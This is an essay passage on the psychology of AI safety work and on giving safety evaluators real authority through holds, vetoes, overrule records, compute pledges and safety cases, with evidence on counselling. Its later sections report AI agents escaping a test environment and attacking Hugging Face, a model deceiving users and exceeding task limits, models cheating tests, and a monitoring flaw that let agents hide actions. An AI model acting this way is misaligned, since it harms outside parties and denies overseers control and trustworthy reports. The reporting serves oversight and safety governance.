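Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote a much bleaker post, "Death with Dignity", on April Fool's Day in 2022. He endorsed a later clarification that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. According to Jeffrey Ladish's summary in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky argues that humanity is very likely doomed because aligning AI is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan. He concludes that people should try to raise the log odds of survival by aiming for dignity.

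The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. Moving from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival roughly doubles the odds, and so does moving from 50% to 67%. Both earn about the same amount of dignity, although the second saves 17 times as many lives in expectation. Of two guaranteed improvements, the one that raises the chance of survival more also raises the log odds more, so the new measure doesn't change which to choose. It mainly changes how the work feels, because someone who expects to fail can still count a small improvement as a real achievement.

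Yudkowsky's framing also discourages desperate acts. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* warns that if a drastic plan looks bad to many people, it probably is.

One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears. Another objected that dignity exists only in human minds, so it is worth nothing if everyone dies. This second reader shared Soares's premise that only outcomes count, and used it to reject a source of comfort. A possible answer is that people do better work when they can see progress, in which case dignity would have value because it helps the outcome.

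Ladish thought the framing was depressing and would make him less effective, though he recognised that other people's minds work differently. His title advises people to play for an "out", which in card games is a card that would still let a losing player win. Rodriguez does something similar. She lets herself feel sad about possible futures in which nothing could have helped, then works as if she is in one where her work matters.

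This seems healthier for most people, but it can make a plan look better than it is. If a project needs three independent strokes of luck, each with a 20% chance, it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. A researcher who assumes all three because she is "playing to her outs" may pass over a duller project that needs only one.

The psychotherapist whose anxious client felt misunderstood has described several other patterns. An engineer quit a job in ageing research because he thought AI would soon make it pointless, and wondered whether to bother flossing his teeth. A scientist at an AI lab had let safety take over his life, and he felt lonely because he lived far from the field's main centres and had nobody to talk to about it in person. A student worked harder than ever and didn't recognise his own burnout. These are clinical observations, with details changed to protect the clients,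 so they can't show how common each pattern is, but they suggest that people need different advice. A news limit might help the scientist, but the engineer needs a reason to do ordinary things when the future is uncertain.

### Do guilt and fear help people work?

Some people fear that if they stopped feeling guilty, they would stop working. Rodriguez said that she relies on fear and guilt to work as hard as she thinks she should. Greenberg accepts that harsh self-criticism often produces results. He borrows a distinction between "dirty fuel" such as self-criticism, which puts people under heavy psychological strain and may end in burnout, and "clean fuel" such as curiosity or the company of colleagues. He doesn't think anyone can switch all at once, and suggests trying other motives on small, low-stakes tasks first.

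The therapist Tim LeBon, in the 80,000 Hours collection, calls guilt potentially useful but shame one of the least constructive emotions, because it makes people hide and avoid help. Litz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about veterans. An evaluator who feels guilty about skipping a test can still run it, but if she concludes that she is a bad person, she has nothing specific to fix.

Soares seems right that guilt is a poor permanent source of motivation, but it seems wrong to conclude that guilt should always be ignored. The evidence on both sides is therapists' experience and people's accounts of themselves. Those accounts may mislead, because someone who has always worked out of guilt doesn't know how much she would do without it.

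### If dangerous AI is close

Many people in the field expect dangerous AI within a few years, and some of them think advice about a sustainable pace assumes time they don't have. One reader of an essay on morale in AI safety, who expected a longer wait than its author did, argued that psychological help suited to a short wait could do harm in a long one, and vice versa.

Suppose a researcher can either work 40 useful hours a week indefinitely, or work 65 hours a week for six months, burn out, and manage only 15 hours a week for the next six. The sprint puts her 650 hours ahead after six months, but by the end of the year she has done 2,080 hours either way. If her recovery takes any longer, she falls behind.

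On these invented numbers, sprinting makes sense only if the important work ends within a year. Even this overstates the case for sprinting, because it assumes the sixty-fifth hour of the week is as productive as the tenth. She also doesn't know when the important work will end. Unlike people working toward a launch, people who sprint because AI might arrive soon have no end date, so they can end up sprinting every year. Short timelines are a better reason to drop unimportant projects than to sleep less.

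### Calm and complacency

Some people in the field worry that staff talk about catastrophe but behave as though theirs were an ordinary job. Techniques that reduce fear could encourage this. After AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, a few people began saying that "we are in the endgame", and they may see a colleague who reads the news only once a day as complacent.

Others in the field quote C. S. Lewis, who wrote that if an atomic bomb was coming, people should be doing sensible human things when it arrived, such as working, listening to music and bathing the children. This is good advice for people who can do nothing about the bomb, but safety staff can do a little about the risks from AI, so for them the sensible things include reporting a weakness and arguing for a delay.

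The evaluator can look at her own actions to check whether she has become calmer by playing down the threat. If she now sleeps well, and at the last launch she still reported every serious fault and recommended a delay when she thought one was needed, her calm has not weakened her work. But if she sleeps well because she has stopped opening the transcripts of failed tests, she is playing down the threat, which in Ojala's studies was associated with doing less about it.

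## Designing safety roles with real authority

An evaluator can be well rested and report every serious fault, and the release can still go ahead. Whether her report can delay it depends on how her employer has set up her job. To give her that authority, the company has to specify what she is responsible for, what she can decide, who can overrule her, what staff and computers she can count on, when her work is finished and who stands in for her.

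### What the role answers for

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness. Fortune (2025) described the job as reducing harms from AI, such as harms to cybersecurity and users' mental health, for $555,000 a year plus equity. The listing, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*, defined the job more narrowly, as leading the strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for tracking new AI abilities that could cause severe harm. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job".

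These descriptions create quite different jobs. Someone responsible for running a framework can tell at the end of a quarter whether she has done it. If she is instead responsible for users' mental health, she is failing as long as any user is unwell.

Altman's warning about the stress is more candid than most job advertisements, but it treats the stress as fixed, even though his company designs the job. *Why OpenAI's $555,000 head of preparedness role may be hard to fill* reports that Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, thought the role was "close to an impossible job" because its holder will probably have to tell Altman to slow down at times. How hard that is depends on what happens after that person tells him, regardless of the high salary.

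One argument for a broad remit is that new dangers don't always fit an old list. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. A tester responsible only for those tests could have called the failures someone else's problem. A company can get most of the advantages of both broad and narrow remits by giving a tester a short list of responsibilities and letting her raise any concern.

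### Advice, a hold or a veto

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group has a formally advisory role. It recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees those decisions.

Having safety staff advise while an executive decides has real merits. The executive can see the contracts, the customers and rivals' plans as well as the test results, and everyone knows who made the decision. Many of the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed preferred this arrangement. The arrangement suits an evaluator less well if her employer also tells the public that she keeps its models safe.

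An evaluator's veto works even when the executive is in a hurry. But it also gives the company a reason to appoint someone who will rarely use it, and an evaluator can misjudge how much a weakness matters.

A timed hold is a middle option. The evaluator could stop a release for three working days on her own signature, after which the hold would lapse unless someone senior extended it. A short hold takes less evidence to justify than a long one, so a company can let more junior staff impose one. A delay is worth it when the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm it would prevent is greater than the cost of the delay. Suppose each day costs $1 million and the harm would be $100 million. A three-day hold is then worth it if the chance of harm is above 3%, and a ten-day hold if it is above 10%. An evaluator who has seen a dangerous answer in a third of her attempts may be confident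 that the chance of harm is above 3% long before she can defend a claim that it is above 10%.

The rule assumes that the delay prevents the harm. A three-day hold often won't prevent it, but it gives people time to find out whether they need ten days. The result also depends on whose losses are included in H. If the company counts only its own losses, and people outside the company would suffer most of the harm, it will release too early.

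OpenAI introduced something close to a timed hold for its training runs in August 2026. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company describes it roughly like this:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light.
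3. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The fourth step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In the evaluator's launch week the burden was on her, so any doubt counted in favour of launching. OpenAI's rule covers training runs and tests, where a pause costs much less than a cancelled launch, so the rule might not last if it were extended to release decisions. The company also doesn't say what happens to someone who pauses an expensive run unnecessarily.

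### Do people use the right to stop?

Offshore drilling workers have long had a similar right, called stop-work authority. It lets anyone on a rig halt a job that looks dangerous, and US safety rules have required it since a 2013 revision.

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had the right to stop work in April 2010, when the rig exploded and eleven people died. They should have realized from a pressure test that day that the well wasn't sealed, but they discussed the readings, settled on a mistaken explanation and carried on. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, a survey a few weeks earlier had found that 46% of the crew thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

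One disaster is a poor guide to how often people use their right to stop work, because no commission investigates the days when somebody stopped a job and no accident followed. A survey about fear doesn't count stopped jobs either. People on that rig may have failed to stop because they misread the danger, because they were afraid, or both, and the remedies differ. A company can reduce misreading by deciding before testing begins which results trigger a hold, so that nobody has to argue about what they mean during the job. To address fear, it can watch what happens to the first person whose hold turns out to be unnecessary. If she loses her next promotion, others will stop using the right, even if it remains in the policy.

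A manager should also be curious about a year without any holds. It may have been a very good year.

### Who can overrule the holder

Someone has to be able to overrule an evaluator who puts a launch on hold, or one evaluator's mistake could stop a company. That person shouldn't be the one whose launch is on hold. When OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, CEO Sam Altman was one of its leaders and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions until he left the committee later that year.

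Other developers also refer hard cases to more senior bodies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. Google DeepMind sends response plans to internal councils for approval.

How closely safety staff should work with the people they check is harder to settle. In July 2026 OpenAI's safety head, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put safety under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. That is a good argument, because faults are easier to fix early in development than in launch week. The drawback is that Glaese is now responsible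 for both the speed and the safety of research, so an evaluator's complaint about speed ultimately goes to her. A month later she told reporters that researchers would be unable to proceed until new safety requirements were met, as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported. So someone in a merged role can side with safety, though Glaese did so just after a very public failure.

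Whoever overrules a recommendation should write down why. In the evaluator's case half a page would do:

- **Finding:** the model answers a dangerous request in about a third of attempts when the request is spread over a dozen messages.
- **Recommendation:** delay two weeks and fix it.
- **Decision and reason:** release on Thursday with added monitoring, because the executive expects the monitoring to catch most attempts.
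- **What would reopen it:** more than three successful attempts in the first week.
- **Signed:** the executive, with the date.

Lawyers may object that such a record will be used in court, and people who expect that may write less honestly. A company could limit the number of records by requiring one only when someone overrules a formal recommendation. Without a record, though, she can't show six months later what she advised, and nobody can check whether the monitoring worked as well as the executive expected. The fourth line probably matters most to her, because it means her finding can be reconsidered after the launch.

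### Promises made before the pressure starts

A company can also commit itself in advance, when no launch is at stake. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, used to contain such a commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version tied each level of capability to a set of protections and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic also committed to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. An employee who thought the protections were inadequate could cite the rule instead of having to persuade anyone that pausing was a good idea.

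Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. One executive reasoned that unilateral commitments make little sense if competitors are racing ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy now includes a safety roadmap, risk reports, external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May.

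The executive's argument about competitors was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Others might answer that a company should correct a rule that no longer makes sense, and that risk reports are more useful to staff than an all-or-nothing trigger that leaders would never act on.

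The problem for staff is partly that the company could change the rule by itself. Someone who took the job because of the pledge might feel something close to betrayal in Shay's sense. A promise would be more dependable if weakening it required, say, six months' notice and the consent of people outside management. Laws are more dependable still, because the company can't repeal them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company handles risks that California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act define.

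### Staff and computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated to this effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The promise was generous and also vague. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity at the time and expected to double it every year:

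| What the promise could mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's use of a fifth of the 2023 machines, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth of the 2023 machines for all four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of whatever the company has | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is fifteen times the smallest. Even under the middle interpretation, the team's share of the company's computing power would have fallen from 20% to 2.5% by the fourth year, and the company would still have kept its promise.

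The OpenAI team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike never received the allocation it was promised, according to a half-dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it and days after both leaders announced their departures. Some members were moving to other teams, according to a person familiar with the situation cited in NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

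OpenAI had said from the beginning that it expected many teams to contribute, so closing one team didn't have to end its pledge of computing power. But the people with the strongest reason to ask for that computing power had left. To be usable, a pledge should specify how the resources are measured, when they are due, who must release them, and who can still claim them if the team closes.

Fixed guarantees can leave computers idle when needs change. To reduce this waste, a team could lend out what it isn't using and keep the right to recall it within a day. A company can also make safety work a condition of risky work. OpenAI, for example, requires its new monitoring for training and evaluations with tools on its more capable models, and estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of those workloads. If the workloads double, the monitoring has to double too, without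 a separate budget decision. This method only covers checks that accompany a workload, so a researcher whose idea is unrelated to the current model still needs her own allocation.

Companies can also reassign staff, as Anthropic reportedly did in 2026 when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That would be a large commitment, but those engineers wouldn't necessarily reduce an evaluator's backlog of tests, and the company could later move them back.

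### What counts as finished

A safety case is one way to define when safety work is finished. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The person writing one starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The qualifiers "acceptably" and "in a given context" help her, because she doesn't have to show that nothing will ever go wrong.

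Apollo Research, an outside group, agreed in November 2026 to carry out a similarly divided assessment inside OpenAI. It will assess four claims about whether a model could secretly work against its developer: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that the model hasn't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An evaluator can test the second claim and report that it doesn't hold without waiting for results on the other three.

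A fixed list of tests is easier to finish than a safety case and harder to fudge, but it can miss new kinds of failure, as happened in July when an OpenAI model got through the existing tests. A safety case can be adapted to a new model, but an author who knows the launch date can choose an argument that supports launching on time. Someone other than the author should therefore try to find flaws in the case within a set number of days, so that the review doesn't take as long as the testing would have.

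### Who takes over

If nobody else can use a safety staff member's powers while she is on holiday, she has a reason not to go. The person covering for her needs the right to place a hold as well as access to her inbox. He also needs a list of open findings, unfinished retests and promises other teams have made to her.

When a safety lead is away, her manager is the obvious stand-in, but he may also be responsible for the launch date. A named deputy is better if he has used her powers at least once before he has to cover for her. Two co-leads share the work and can cover for each other, though OpenAI's Superalignment team had two and lost both within days of each other.

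Turnover in OpenAI's Preparedness role shows how much continuity matters. Aleksander Mądry led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI reassigned him without a public announcement. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, also left quietly and described himself as an intern on a healthcare project, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He later became head of recruiting, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman wants to pay some lucky person $555,000 a year*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work and that the chair of the Safety Advisory Group rotated every year.

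Planned rotation spares one person from carrying the job indefinitely, and colleagues know when the handover is coming. But a chair with a one-year term may have three months left when a difficult launch begins, and an executive who dislikes her advice can wait for her term to end.

### Ninety days of work and sixty days to do it

These choices come together when there isn't enough time. Suppose six evaluators have ten working days before a release, which gives them 60 person-days. Their test plan needs 90:

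| Test | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Dangerous requests in a single message | 10 |
| Dangerous requests spread over many messages | 25 |
| Unsupervised work with tools, such as a web browser | 30 |
| Requests in other languages | 10 |
| Retesting fixes and writing the report | 15 |

Often nobody makes a decision and the evaluators work late. That can't succeed here, because even if all six also worked through two weekends, they would have 84 person-days, six short of the 90 they need. Borrowing three engineers would also fall short if each needs three days to learn the work and takes up one day of an evaluator's time. Nine people would then provide only 78 person-days over the ten days, instead of 90.

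That leaves three honest choices:

| Choice | Release | What nobody knows at release | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the whole plan | Day 15 | Whatever the plan didn't cover | The tool tests could plausibly reveal a fault that would stop the launch |
| Drop the tool tests and record the gap | Day 10 | How the model behaves with tools | A very similar model passed the same tests recently |
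| Release with tools switched off | Day 11, with tools from day 16 at the earliest | Whether users will find a way around the restriction | Most customers can do without tools for a week |

The third choice takes an extra day because somebody has to check that the tools are off. If the check takes four person-days, the team needs 64 person-days before release, which is more than ten days' work for six people. The remaining 30 person-days of work then take another five days. OpenAI did something similar with its model Astra in September 2026, when it planned a release but kept the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

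Even these numbers are optimistic, because they leave out illness and meetings. If everyone spends a fifth of their time in meetings, the full plan will take 19 working days.

The lead evaluator should set out the options on the first day and recommend one. The executive should choose, because he is trading a known loss against an uncertain harm. The evaluator signs a statement of what her team tested, what it found and what it left out. The executive signs for his choice and for accepting what was left untested. If he picks the third option, the engineer who runs the product signs a statement that the tools are off.

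His fourth possible request is to release the model on day ten with tools on and a report that reads as if the plan were complete. In that case she needs to place her hold, which gives his superior three days to decide in writing. No one on her team ever signs a statement that the model is safe.

### When findings changed plans in 2026

OpenAI changed its plans several times in 2026 because of safety problems. After its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs stayed on hold after that. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* noted that this was not a pause on all research, training or products.

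The pause followed an attack on another company, so it is weak evidence that staff can stop anything by writing a report. An evaluator could reasonably wonder whether the same warning would have worked a month before the attack.

OpenAI's Astra model is a better case. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says that expert assessments and a few days of internal tests had led it to conclude the night before that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large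 training run on 28 August and had judged the safeguards sufficient for release by 1 September.

The delay also gave staff a visible result, which safety work rarely does. When OpenAI tested its own models in situations with a tempting chance to cheat, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 56% of the time and Astra never did.

The most striking case came at the end of September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had deceived users more than its predecessor and had exceeded the limits of its tasks without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, who became interim safety head when Heidecke left, publicly explained the decision. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT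 within weeks, so shelving it was probably a considerable loss.

It is harder to say how much staff influenced the decision, because Rai doesn't report who first recommended shelving the model, whether anyone wanted to ship it, or whether Jain could have blocked the launch alone. Leaders may also have been unusually willing to listen that month, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling for a slower pace and OpenAI's experimental models were already in the news for security breaches. A safety team would learn more from a case in which a finding delayed a profitable launch without public pressure or press interest.

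### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can see that a company hasn't released a model, but only insiders can see whether it has stopped a training run, and news reports of the August pause rest mostly on OpenAI's word. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model got limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. It said it had fixed the flaws it found in the meantime, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

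Outsiders have had some access to OpenAI's monitoring system. From 21 July to 11 August, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine it. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact sensitive details from the public summary.

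On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

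These assessors could eventually help answer the question about influence, if they can see what the safety staff recommended and what happened next. So far, the agreed assessments mainly cover the models and the safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its controls from research to public release. It is useful as a statement of intent, but it comes from the company being assessed.

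### The weight of a veto

Authority can make the burden heavier. An evaluator who can only advise can say that the decision was someone else's. If she has a veto, then by Thompson's test she could have done otherwise every time she let a model through. If she reviews twenty releases a year, stops two, and one of the other eighteen does serious harm, she and her colleagues will remember that release.

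There is good reason to prefer a timed hold, which lets an evaluator delay a release for a fixed period. It makes her answerable for raising the alarm but leaves the final decision with someone paid to make it. Two people could also share the power, with either able to place a hold and both needed to lift it. Some excellent evaluators won't want this power, and a company that forces it on them may make them anxious gatekeepers and lose their skill as testers.

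But the objection can't justify leaving the evaluator without authority. She already felt answerable for the release when she had no authority over it, so withholding authority doesn't reliably remove the burden. The studies of job control also suggest that having a say over their work is good for people on average.

### Lending the company a good name

A well-designed role can also help a company look careful without changing what it does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this kind of complaint about OpenAI's outside assessors, noting that the company can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article lists are real. The same complaint applies to employees, because an impressive title and a half-million-dollar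 salary reassure customers whether or not anyone takes the employee's advice.

One defence is to publish how often the company takes that advice. Each year it could report how many times safety staff recommended a delay, how many times leaders agreed and how long the delays lasted. These totals could mislead if, for example, leaders accepted nine of twelve recommendations, but the nine delays lasted only a day each and the three rejected recommendations concerned the year's biggest launches. The report should therefore list the rejected recommendations separately, with the reasons, and an outsider should be able to check the list against the signed records.

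Some companies will refuse because the details would help rivals or attackers. They could still show the full list to a board committee that excludes the chief executive, and let the safety staff check that nothing is missing.

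## Counselling, peer support, leave and protection from harmful material

Few executives object to paying for counselling, though they may resist giving evaluators the power to hold back a release. More than half of British employers have a formal wellbeing strategy, according to figures cited in *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (Fleming, 2023). Counselling and employee assistance programmes, which typically offer a helpline or a few sessions of therapy, are among the most common measures.

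### Helping the person or changing the job

The best evidence on whether to support individuals or change their work comes from studies of doctors. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) pooled 19 studies with 1,550 physicians, nearly all of them randomised trials. Twelve of the 20 comparisons tested programmes for individuals, such as mindfulness or communication training. The other eight tested changes to the work, and five of those only rescheduled shifts or reduced the workload.

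They measured each effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The last column below converts this into the chance that a randomly chosen physician from the programme is less exhausted than one from the control group, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If the programme had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Programme | Standardised difference | Exhaustion score (control group: 17.9) | Chance of being less exhausted |
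|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the individual | −0.18 | 16.2 | 55% |
| Changed the work | −0.45 | 13.9 | 62% |

Both effects are modest on a scale of 0 to 54. The difference between the two rows is fairly weak evidence, because it compares different studies in different hospitals and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Only three studies tried anything more ambitious than changing schedules or workloads.

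Other reviewers broadly agree. In *Contribution of a positive psychology-based conceptual framework in reducing physician burnout*, six of the ten studies with favourable results had changed the system, while eight of the eleven without a significant result had targeted individual physicians. But *Psychosocial interventions for managing occupational stress and burnout among medical doctors* describes the effects of purely organisational changes as mixed, and points out that nobody can remove life-and-death decisions from medicine. A company can't remove the danger from safety work either. A review cited in *Burnout among physicians* found that programmes for individuals helped for six months or less, while combining them with organisational changes helped for a year or more, which seems a good reason to do both.

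Office workers resemble safety staff more than surgeons do. *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) used a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations to compare people who had taken part in resilience training, mindfulness, wellbeing apps and similar programmes with people who hadn't. Participants appeared no better off on any of several measures.

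The survey took place at one point in time, so a useful programme could look useless if unhappy people were more likely to join. Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre gives this explanation for the slightly worse wellbeing of participants in some programmes. However, Fleming's earlier paper describes two large studies of workplace wellness programmes that found little or no benefit, and at least one was randomised, which avoids this problem. In one of the studies, the employees who used the programme were already healthier than the rest.

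Low participation limits the benefit further. In a study of a mindfulness app at two British organisations, about 13% of workers took part. If the app improved participants' wellbeing by 0.4 standard deviations, the workforce average would rise by only about 0.05.

These findings don't justify refusing therapy to someone who is ill. Panagioti and colleagues found no study that selected physicians because they had severe burnout, and Fleming looked at programmes meant to keep people well rather than treat them. An employer should buy counselling for the people who need treatment, but shouldn't expect it to make an overworked team less exhausted. NICE, Britain's health guidance body, advises employers not to replace organisational change with programmes for individuals, although it also recommends offering everyone mindfulness, yoga or meditation.

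### What exists for AI safety staff

Safety staff can use peer groups, a few online programmes, and directories of therapists and coaches who know the field, besides whatever their employers provide. Many research fellowships now have a community health manager, who looks after fellows' welfare. These managers are usually not counsellors, and they often have so little time that they only hear about a problem once it is serious.

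The best-documented programme is the CBT Lab, Rethink Wellbeing's eight-week online course in cognitive behavioural therapy for effective altruists. Participants meet in groups of five or six for 90 minutes a week with a trained volunteer, and practise from a workbook between sessions. A clinical psychologist supervises the volunteers. The course takes about five hours a week, and participants pay what they can, including nothing. Participants in Rethink Wellbeing's 2024 programmes included employees of the AI Safety Institute.

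Rethink Wellbeing based its claim of eight extra working hours a week on its 2024 data. One of its staff has also put the figure at four to eight. The organisation reports that 59 people started the course and 48 completed the surveys needed for a comparison. On average, they worked 2.7 hours a week more than before and rated themselves about 19% more productive, which the organisation counted as another 5.2 hours.

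If the 11 people missing from the comparison gained nothing, the average gain falls from 7.9 hours to 6.4. This adjustment doesn't make up for the lack of a control group. The organisation acknowledges that the comparison leaves out dropouts and that it didn't assign people at random. It has invited outsiders to analyse the data and repeat the test.

The parts of this result look less stable than the total. In 2023, 42 participants reported a similar total gain of 8.6 hours, but five of those came from working longer, as the average week rose from 23 hours to 28. In 2024, most of the gain came from feeling more productive. For 2025, Rethink Wellbeing again reported about eight extra hours, and about six extra "impactful" hours.

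An increase in working hours from a base of 23 a week is weak evidence of how the course would affect an evaluator who works 60. If she struggles to stop working, longer hours could even be a sign that the course had failed. The organisation avoids making productivity a goal during the course because obsession with impact often contributes to poor mental health.

The course takes about 40 hours over eight weeks. If participants really gain eight hours a week from it, they recover that time in five weeks. If they gain only one hour a week, it takes 40 weeks, by which time the benefit may have faded, as it did in the studies of doctors. The organisation's estimate of the course's value assumes that the gain lasts a year, but the published comparison ends at week 12. A good test would give half the applicants a place now and the other half a place three months later, and compare the two groups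 before the second half starts.

Even so, the course is cheap and its methods are well established, so an evaluator who likes the idea of a group risks little by trying it.

### Therapists with room and staff who can't find one

One coach who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years has had perhaps a dozen inquiries from them outside conferences, and took on fewer than half. An online channel for the community's coaches and therapists has 122 members, and a directory lists 80 providers. The coach concluded that there was plenty of capacity but people weren't using it. However, one person looking for a therapist who understood AI safety found the existing lists not very helpful, and Rethink Wellbeing says few therapists know the community at all.

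Both could be right. Suppose half of the 80 listed providers are coaches, who can't treat depression. Half of the 40 therapists have no free places, and only a third of the remaining 20 can legally treat someone who lives in California. An evaluator there would have about seven people to choose from, and she couldn't tell from the list who they are. These numbers are invented, but a directory's manager could find the real ones by phoning every provider listed.

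It is also unclear how many people are looking for help. Rethink Wellbeing has said that 74% of effective altruists have support needs that are unmet or only partly met, but elsewhere it applies the same 74% to those with poor mental health. It estimates that about one in three effective altruists has poor mental health, so the second version would mean roughly 25% of the community. The organisation also reports that many effective altruists are averse to looking after themselves, and that more than 60% prefer peer groups, which would leave some therapists with unfilled hours however many people need support.

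An employer can pay for staff to see any therapist they choose, and give them an hour in the working week to find one. Searching through 80 profiles is hard for someone who is already exhausted.

### Sick leave and sabbaticals

Sick leave is for people too ill to work, and a sabbatical is a long planned break for people who aren't. Nobody seems to have tested either on safety staff. The studies of doctors suggest that a rest helps for longer if something about the job changes before the person comes back, so a manager should agree on a change before the leave ends, such as one fewer launch that quarter or a colleague to share the reports.

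Taking leave is much harder on a short contract. A fellow who is ill for two weeks of a twelve-week fellowship loses a sixth of it, and her next application may depend on what she finished. Fellowships could extend the contract by the time lost to illness, which in this case would cost two more weeks' stipend.

Some people suggest that new staff write a plan before they start, listing their own warning signs and the time off they intend to take, and share it with their manager. That should make it less awkward to ask for the time later. But a manager who isn't entirely trustworthy could misuse a written list of the employee's weaknesses, so the plan should probably include the dates and leave out the medical history.

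### What staff can tell a therapist

Some people in the field claim that non-disclosure agreements stop staff from discussing their work with an outside therapist, so they can never talk about what is troubling them. When this came up on one forum, a reader asked whether OpenAI really forbids it or whether the problem was hypothetical. The answer depends on the terms of each agreement, which many staff probably haven't checked.

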